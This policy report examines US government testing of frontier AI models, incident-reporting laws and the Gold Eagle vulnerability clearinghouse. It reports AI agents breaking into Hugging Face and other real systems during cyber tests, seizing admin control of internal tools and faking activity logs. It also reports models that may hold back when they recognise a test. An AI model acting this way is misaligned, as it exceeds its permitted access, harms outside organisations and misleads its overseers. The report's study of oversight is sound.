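OpenAI has been the most open about taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model before release. He said the review was optional and added, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and that officials had worked closely with OpenAI on GPT-5.6. Both of those reviews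 came before the framework was complete.

The government has affected releases. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The public got the model on 9 July. Hours after OpenAI announced the limited release, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its own strongest cyber model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026).

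It is harder to show that a test result caused any of this. The best evidence is that the government lifted the June export ban on Anthropic's models after its testers had examined the safeguards. Officials have not said whether a test prompted their request about GPT-5.6. No developer has publicly linked a delay to a finding made under the completed framework.

*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own researchers' concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. A benchmark of hacking ability could easily have missed this problem, because it measures a model's skill rather than what the model tends to do.

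A review can be useful without delaying a model's release. When the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it gave OpenAI the chance to fix them. If the current reviews have led to similar fixes, the secrecy hides the scheme's successes as well as its failures.

### What different kinds of access reveal

A government may have access to a model and still know little about it. Test results depend on which version the testers get and what the developer tells them about it.

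| What testers get | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer version, with safeguards on | What an ordinary user could make the model do, and which tricks get past the safeguards | What the model could do for someone who stole it or found a better trick |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | More of the model's underlying ability to attack | How well the safeguards protect the public |
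| Models used only inside the company | Dangerous behaviour months before a launch | Changes the developer makes before release |
| The developer's own test results and records | Past failures, training methods and risks that staff already know about | Anything the developer did not test or left out |

Testers learn most from comparing what a model does with its safeguards off and with them on. If it can take over a network with them off but refuses with them on, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the testers should spend their remaining time trying to break them. Developers often give models with reduced safeguards to the American centre for this reason, according to *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

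Such tests can themselves cause harm. When AISI gave agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models access to the live internet with some cyber safeguards off, the agents took unauthorised actions online in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. A government that asks for an unrestricted model therefore needs a secure place to run it and staff to watch it during the test.

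The reported preference for launch-ready models leaves out the third kind of access. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model, so a review in the last month before launch would have come too late to prevent it. To catch such problems, a government would need access at intervals during development, or at least reports from the developer when it starts using a more capable model internally.

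Where the model runs also matters. If officials test it through the company's own service, the developer may be able to see the classified tasks. Running a copy inside a government system avoids this, but the government then has to protect a model that foreign spies would like to steal. The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping sensitive model details and threat data together in federal systems could attract attackers.

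### Limits of a short test

A government can run existing tests in thirty days, but a range like AISI's Zero Energy takes months to build, so the government has to prepare its tests well before it receives the model.

Good tests also become saturated, which means the strongest models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure how much better one is than another. This has already happened to Zero Energy. An agency that relied on an older range would learn only that the new model had passed, as all its recent competitors had.

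A model may also score well on a test because its training data included the answers. In October, Scale AI, which supplies AI data and tests, released 600 chemistry questions, the first benchmark from its partnership with the American centre. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need tests that are new to every model, because models learn the widely distributed ones.

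In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues instead for public, standardised tests whose results outsiders can interpret. Taylor set up the American centre and now runs an AI company. Both arguments have merit, and an agency can largely satisfy both by publishing its methods and old tasks while keeping current tasks secret.

Models that recognise a test are a harder problem. A simulated network may have no real users or unusually tidy files, and a model that notices this may behave more cautiously than it would in a customer's network. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because a model that fails to take over a network may lack the skill or may have held back. Testers can make their networks more realistic and compare the model's behaviour with what the developer sees after release, but neither method rules out the problem.

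A model may also fail a test because of the tools that testers gave it. Results depend heavily on a model's harness, so an agency that uses a basic one could place a model below the NSA's threshold even though a well-equipped attacker would get much more from it. Test reports should describe the setup, and testers should try at least one setup that a skilled attacker would choose.

A successful run can mislead testers who look only at the outcome. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. If an agent books the right flight, for example, checking the booking will not show a serious mistake it made along the way. In a cyber test, an agent might reach its target after damaging a system it had no permission to touch.

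Finally, a range shows what a model can do alone, but many attackers will use it as an assistant. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which introduces a draft guide from CAISSI, covers how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows. Testers can compare people who have the model with similar people who do not, but this takes volunteers and time that a 30-day review may not allow. NIST published the draft on 24 November and will accept comments until 22 February.

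### CAISSI's capacity and independence

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The comparison leaves out whatever the NSA spends on its classified tests, so it understates what the United States can do. Still, $10 million is a small budget for the body that leads civilian testing in the country where most frontier developers are.

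The cost of running a model explains little of the shortage. GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 per run on Zero Energy, and a thousand runs at that price would use less than 2% of CAISSI's annual budget. The main expense is the specialists who design ranges, check results and work out why a model failed, and they can earn far more at the companies they test. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology named staff as well as computing power when she compared CAISSI's resources with those of the big companies.

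The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre, which still has no statute of its own.

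The centre also publishes much less than it used to. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that it had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported a role for the NSA but wanted the research published where possible, because it helps other researchers and had warned businesses about weaknesses in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July and the draft guide in November. But the assessment covers a Chinese model and the guide covers a method, so neither shows that the centre could publish unfavourable findings about an American company.

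In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Political staff could also exaggerate a finding against a company the president dislikes. Anthropic's supporters might well suspect this of a finding against the company, given its quarrel with the Pentagon. Either kind of interference would be hard to detect, because an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for a change.

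Others think a closer connection to the White House could help. CAISI is small and sits several levels below the officials who make decisions about frontier models. Under the June order, NIST is only one of several bodies that the lead agencies must consult. With a direct line, the centre could warn the National Cyber Director within hours. If the White House relied on the centre's work, it might also ask Congress to give the centre more money.

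The same office could both listen to the testers and control what they publish. So far, Burns's removal and the pause in publication favour the critics' view. A larger budget request would support the hopeful view, as would a published finding that embarrassed an American developer. The White House could easily reduce the suspicion by putting the reporting line in writing and letting the centre's scientists sign off on their own conclusions.

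### The proposal for outside assessors

The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The NSA has another possible conflict of interest, because it wants the models for its own work. It has reportedly used a version of Mythos to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

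The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities, non-profit bodies and companies run these centres under long-term relationships with government agencies. Twelve agencies sponsor 42 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation suggests four with experience in AI and security, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would assess the models and standards, while cleared officials would keep the final decision. Federal agencies already divide the work in a similar way when they buy cloud services through FedRAMP.

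Such centres have an advantage over private testing firms. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Private firms often depend on that money, and a developer can limit their access or stop using them. The centres also have secure buildings and staff who can handle classified tests.

They are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would appoint them, and the Federation itself counts their existing relationships with the agencies as a strength. An assessor could find a badly designed test or a wrong score, but would offer little protection against a White House that wanted a particular answer, especially if the assessor's report stayed classified. Sending copies to the congressional intelligence committees would help, because members of both parties could then see when officials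 had overruled the assessor.

The Federation admits that adding another body to the process would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. However, staff who assess models would have to give up other work, and the centres would compete with developers for the same specialists. If an assessor needed one week of a 30-day review, the NSA would lose almost a quarter of its testing time. Some developers might stop volunteering if the review were longer.

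The government could avoid most of that delay by having the assessors review the benchmark every few months instead of reviewing every model. They would ask whether the tests were still hard enough, whether the tools matched what attackers use and whether the threshold made sense. They would review an individual model only when the developer disputed its designation or its result was close to the threshold.

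The second half of the proposal is easier to carry out. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. A regional power company or a small security firm now cannot tell whether it qualifies or what it should improve. Public criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot. Writing and updating them would take staff time, but the government's stated reason for hiding the partners' names does not apply to the criteria.

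## How governments find out about incidents

Tests show what a model can do under conditions that officials choose. To learn what attackers and AI agents have done to real organisations, governments depend mostly on reports from the companies involved. These reports describe different kinds of event, and different people hold the facts:

- A hospital, power company or other operator reports an attack on its own systems. It can describe the damage but often cannot tell who was behind it or whether they used AI.
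- A developer reports that a customer misused its model. It can see the customer's requests, sometimes before the victim notices anything, but it may not know whether the attack worked.
- A company running an AI agent reports a control incident, in which the model itself is the source of the trouble. Only that company has full records of what it asked the agent to do and what the agent did instead.

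Reports of software flaws are a separate matter, because a flaw can exist for years before anyone exploits it.

Developers have voluntarily reported misuse of their models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and told the authorities and affected organisations while it investigated, although no American law specifically required developers to do so.

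### Who knew about the Hugging Face and Claude incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it published an account and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

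OpenAI's later technical report gives the company's timeline. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity during a test. The next day the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Law enforcement therefore had the victim's report at least four days before anyone knew where the attack came from.

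It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the article gives no date and names no agency. In an update to its first public statement on 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It was still notifying the owners of services its models had reached.

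OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June responders traced an alert to a cyber test and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. A report to the government on any of those dates would have come before the break-in at Hugging Face.

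Outsiders still cannot judge how well OpenAI handled these warnings. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour over 18 days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In the most serious, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account does not mention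 a report to any government.

Six days passed between discovery and publication, so a legal deadline counted from discovery would have made little difference. The longer delay came before discovery. The first incident dated from April, and the first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. An incident will go unreported if the victim does not notice it and the developer does not read its logs.

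More cases emerged later. According to Mission Local, Meta disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

### What the law requires

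The main rules differ in who has to report and how much harm has to occur before they have to. The table gives the status of each rule on 6 December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (United States) | A substantial cyber incident at a covered operator, or a ransom payment by one | 72 hours after the operator reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | CISA | No duty yet: the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October |
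| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026; fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027; fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
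| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Changes to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Serious AI incidents and near misses, not yet defined | Not yet announced | Not yet announced | A government proposal, not law |

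CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, covers attacks on operators. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, and companies objected to its scope, its cost and its overlap with other federal reporting duties (MeriTalk, 2026). CISA missed its September target for finishing the rule, which was still under White House review on 11 November. Until the rule is final, an AI developer or a company like Hugging Face cannot be sure whether it will be covered and have to report. In the meantime, CISA encourages private companies to report voluntarily.

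California's law is aimed at developers. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

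SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below it. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

KQED says the law also excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only deception that a test is designed to bring out, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the state had some reason to ask whether the fourth definition applied. Snow may still have been right, because faked logs do not by themselves show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

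Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office's reporting portal is open to the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so a victim or a worried employee can report an incident too. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Developers face civil penalties under the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but the state can't penalize a company for failing to report an incident unless it finds out about the failure.

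New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, notes that it adopts some of California's definitions. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, the same four items California requires. The attorney general enforces the Act, and victims cannot sue under it. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, described the fines before the final amendments. The shorter deadline is an improvement, but it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face hack if New York's reporting threshold works like California's.

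Of the reporting rules in force, the EU's AI Act covers the widest range of incidents. Serious incidents under the Act include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act requires developers to report these without "undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

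British ministers have said much less about how their rule would work. The bill as introduced in 2025 would require essential services and some of their suppliers to notify a regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of a significant cyber incident, and to send a full report within 72 hours. On 12 October 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments covering AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the same article, Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, says he thinks the reporting duty will have little effect unless companies also monitor their AI agents. He cites the case of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

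### The voluntary practices of October 2026

Four days after Narayan's speech, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The practices followed a NIST workshop in May and a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov. Their main advance is a definition that does not depend on how much harm an agent has done.

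A summary in the National Law Review defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task or keep humans in charge. The summary defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies count unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment as well as hacking.

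An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a web page telling agents to delete a company's files, and an agent reads the page and obeys. The agencies treat the deletion as instructed, so it is an ordinary cyberattack. If the agent deletes the files because that seems a quick way to finish its task, it is a control incident. The victim sees the same damage in both cases, and the operator may need days to analyze its logs and tell them apart, so a first report should not have to wait for that analysis.

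The Claude cases show that the line can be hard to draw even with good logs. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and set no limits on where they could look, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A company could argue on those grounds that its agent only followed instructions. The word "implicit" weakens that argument, because everyone involved understood that a test did not include attacks on real businesses.

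When something goes wrong, the practices ask the operator to do the following:

1. Keep the evidence, including the model's weights, time-stamped logs and a record of the actions that its controls blocked.
2. Tell every organisation whose systems the agent compromised, even one that it only passed through.
3. Make any reports that the law requires.
4. Send CAISSI and the NSA a voluntary account of incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.

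Under these definitions, OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would very probably have counted as a control incident, because agents had taken over a system their operator used to control them. The practices might therefore have led to a warning six days before the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI could have ignored them without penalty.

Two staff of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, writing in a National Law Review summary, expect the practices to gain force anyway. Courts may use them to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, and customers and insurers may write them into contracts. This would give careful companies a reason to follow the practices, though a court would usually apply them only after someone had been harmed.

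### Legal protection for companies that share information

Customers may sue a company over what it discloses about an attack, and competitors who exchange such information may break antitrust law. The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies from this liability when they share indicators of a cyber threat, such as the address of a malicious server, with the federal government or each other.

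The law expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since revived it through temporary spending bills, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. A longer renewal has failed despite support from both parties because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, will not allow one unless it also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

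The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for a bill from its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, to extend the law through 2035. The full House had not voted on it by October. Senator Gary Peters has two bills with a similar end date, one of which would also protect companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse.

The effect of this uncertainty seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the law's status might be discouraging new organisations from starting to share. His members had already decided to share, so he can readily see whether they have stopped, but he is less able to tell how many other companies never started.

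Daniel would prefer a shorter renewal that gives Congress time to update the definitions for AI. He thinks the existing ones could cover much of what companies need to share, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Control incidents raise a similar problem because a developer's explanation of why its own model ignored its limits fits the law less well than a stolen password or a newly exploited flaw, which is plainly information about a threat. CAISSI and the NSA most want to read that explanation.

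### One incident under each rule

Suppose a California developer is testing an unreleased model in February 2027 when an agent breaks into an Ohio hospital billing company and copies 200,000 patient records. Nobody is hurt, and the billing company doesn't notice. The developer finds the break-in when it reviews its logs in May.

Even if the CIRCIA rule is in effect by then, nobody has to report to CISA in February, because the billing company doesn't know about the attack. The company's 72 hours to report would start in May, if the developer tells it about the attack and the final rule covers such companies. CIRCIA would not require the developer to report an attack on someone else's network.

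The developer would probably not have to report the incident to California, since the agent injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. It might have to if the agent had also deceived the developer's monitoring system. New York's rule would probably give the same result.

The EU duty would probably not apply, because the model is unreleased and the patients are American. If the model were already on sale in Europe and the records belonged to a French hospital, the theft might count as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Britain's proposed duty would not cover an attack in Ohio.

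Only the October practices describe the event well. Under them, the developer should inform the billing company and then voluntarily report the event to CAISSI and the NSA. State data-breach laws would probably require the billing company to notify patients, but the notice would not have to explain why an AI agent attacked the company.

Some of these answers would change if the agent had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died. The developer would then have to tell California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Both states would still learn of a February death only in May, because the developer had not looked at its logs before then.

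Suppose instead that a paying customer ordered the attack, using a released model. The October definition would not cover this, because it is misuse rather than a control incident. The state laws would require a report only if the harm were catastrophic. The developer could close the customer's account and tell no one, even though it might be the only party that knew which other companies the customer had attacked.

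### Should reporting be mandatory?

The record from July is fairly good evidence in favor of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts within days of discovering that their models had broken into other companies, and gave far more detail than California's short form would have required. Anthropic looked for incidents because a competitor had admitted one. A company that reports by choice can also describe uncertain findings that its lawyers might remove from a compulsory report.

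Voluntary disclosure can put honest companies at a disadvantage, because they attract investigations and bad publicity while silent competitors look safer. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. That did not mean other developers had none, and Meta later disclosed one. A legal duty to disclose would treat all companies alike only if someone could detect the incidents that companies hid.

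California has not yet shown that it can find out about incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports could mean that no incident has met the reporting threshold or that developers have not reported those that did, and the state has few ways to tell which. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to carry out the law, concludes that California will have to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

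OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law in August, after lobbying against it the year before. It wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address incidents that nobody notices, but the wording Engadget quotes does not mention reporting. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another incident like the Hugging Face one and still have no duty to tell the state.

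Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, objects that smaller developers would struggle to pay for such monitoring, which would protect established companies from competition. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. The objection is a good reason to limit costly monitoring to developers with large revenues or dangerous models, as SB 53 already does with some of its duties, but it doesn't justify excusing any developer from filing a short report after a known break-in.

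Having to meet several reporting deadlines for one event can also divert a company's staff from dealing with the attack. SB 53 partly addresses this: California may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. Congress or CISA could make this provision useful by creating one form that satisfies several authorities. The voluntary October practices are probably not equivalent as they stand, because they set no deadline.

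Fear of lawsuits affects both kinds of reporting. CIRCIA shields the reports it requires from public-records requests and limits their use in court and by regulators. SB 53 exempts reports from California's public-records law. The October practices cannot grant immunity, and they do not address whether a company's internal investigation stays confidential in court. The National Law Review summary therefore advises companies to involve lawyers in these investigations, which may protect the companies but could also delay what they tell the government. Congress could protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that prosecutors and victims could still build a case from other evidence.

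Near misses are better suited to voluntary reporting. Whether an event carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk is a matter of judgement, and a developer may run hundreds of thousands of tests a year. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm officials with minor events or encourage companies to stop looking for them. Successful break-ins are rarer and easier to identify. A law could require a company to send a brief notice whenever it learns that its agent has entered someone else's system without permission, even if no one was hurt. The company could explain what happened in a later report.

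Officials also need the staff and the legal means to act on what they receive. CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November, uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, which helps analysts notice when several victims have suffered the same kind of attack. However, Daniel says CISA has been issuing fewer alerts and NIST now adds detail to only some published vulnerabilities, which he blames on staff and budget cuts at both agencies. CAISSI is supposed to receive the voluntary reports on control incidents, but it has to handle them with the same small budget that funds its model tests.

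Reports can also stop at the first office that receives them. California is allowed, but not required, to pass reports to the federal government, and it must first give strong weight to trade secrets and security. If a developer in San Francisco reported an agent that was still attacking companies in other states, CISA would need to know the same day. California and CISA could agree on when to forward such reports and whom to call without waiting for Congress.

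## Can flaws be repaired as fast as AI finds them?

Unlike most incident reports, a report of a software flaw can come before anyone has exploited the flaw, which gives the software's maker a chance to prevent damage. AI has greatly increased the number of flaw reports in 2026. But a report does not protect anyone until someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it.

### From discovery to installation

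Suppose a researcher asks a frontier model to examine a free software library that displays medical scans. Three volunteers maintain the library, a dozen companies build it into their products, and several hundred hospitals use those products. Within hours the model reports a flaw that would let an attacker take over a computer that doctors use to view scans.

Someone then has to validate the report by checking that the flaw exists and that an attacker could reach it. A model can help by writing a test that triggers the flaw. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, published in July, Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling such reports, described validation and repair as still largely human work. She noted that makers had patched 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws that Anthropic had reported. Makers may have patched many of the others since, but 6% was a low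 share three months after Project Glasswing began.

False reports have become less of a problem. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from a model's mistakes. A volunteer still has to read every real report, so a better model can increase the maintainers' workload by finding more real flaws, even if it produces fewer false reports.

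Other researchers are probably running similar models on the same library, so the volunteers may receive several reports of the same flaw in different words. Software can quickly compare the reports and merge the duplicates if they all arrive in one place.

The researcher should tell the maintainers privately and withhold the details until a patch is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, advises organisations on how to receive such reports. According to CPO Magazine, the guide recommends that organisations specify what evidence they want, promise not to use hacking laws against researchers who act in good faith, and say how long a finding must stay secret. Moussouris objects that the guide leaves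 out the international standard on investigating and repairing reported flaws.

The volunteers can ask a model to draft a patch, possibly in minutes, but they still have to check that the new code displays every kind of scan correctly and does not create another flaw. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes. The dozen companies then have to update their own products, and the volunteers may not know who those companies are. Attackers are often faster. The security firm Mandiant found in March that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

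At the hospital, AI can list the affected computers and suggest which to update first, but staff still cannot use their only scanner while it restarts. They have to test the update, find a time when no patient needs the machine, and have a way to reverse the change if it fails. If the computer runs an operating system that its maker no longer supports, the update may not install. The hospital can then only disconnect the computer from most of the network until it can afford a replacement.

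AI has therefore sped up the early steps far more than the later ones. A government that pays only for more scanning will mostly add to the backlog facing the volunteers and the hospital.

### How Gold Eagle works

Gold Eagle, which the White House announced on 14 July 2026, is the US government's attempt to manage the queue of flaws awaiting repair. The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from many sources, sorts them and passes them to the people who can make repairs.

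Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer. The White House (2026) says it uses the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it needed no new law but came with no new money from Congress. CISA already had legal authority to receive reports of flaws affecting critical infrastructure and to coordinate their disclosure, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

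Gold Eagle takes in large numbers of AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards become cases in an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), according to ExecutiveGov (2026). Coordinators there contact the software's makers and agree with them on when to publish. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this work since 1988 and used VINCE since 2020. Someone who finds a flaw in the ordinary way should still report it directly to VINCE, and a company under attack should use separate incident channels.

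In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official says engineers from industry and government will decide which flaws matter most and help fix them. These engineers could write the medical library's patch with its volunteers, trace the dozen companies and warn the hospitals. That would save far more time than another scan.

Gold Eagle cannot require researchers to report flaws, companies to patch them or hospitals to install the patches. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies about repairs, and since the June order it has told them to focus on flaws that pose a demonstrable risk. Those orders generally do not apply to private companies, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes.

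### Doubts about Gold Eagle

A month after the launch, security experts gave Cybersecurity Dive a long list of concerns, the most immediate of which was staffing. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports. That should help with sorting, but an analyst may still have to persuade a reluctant company that its product is unsafe, or get a dozen companies to agree on a date.

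Moussouris also pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants. Researchers outside it will scan what they like and report flaws to the software's maker. Lorenc agreed that few people would go to Gold Eagle first, but thought they would use it for flaws that needed national coordination, which is a smaller and more realistic job than the White House described.

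Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Industry had already started three similar schemes: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, gives the best answer to Stamos in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. He thinks shared information would be especially useful to towns and small infrastructure operators, which may lack the resources to find and deal with new flaws themselves. Akrites and Athena concentrate on open-source software, and a small water utility is unlikely to belong to either.

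Putting the Treasury in charge is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which explains the Treasury's interest. But makers and researchers have come to trust the CERT Coordination Center over decades, and they already work with CISA. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under the current administration. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, which reduces the problem but doesn't replace the staff who left.

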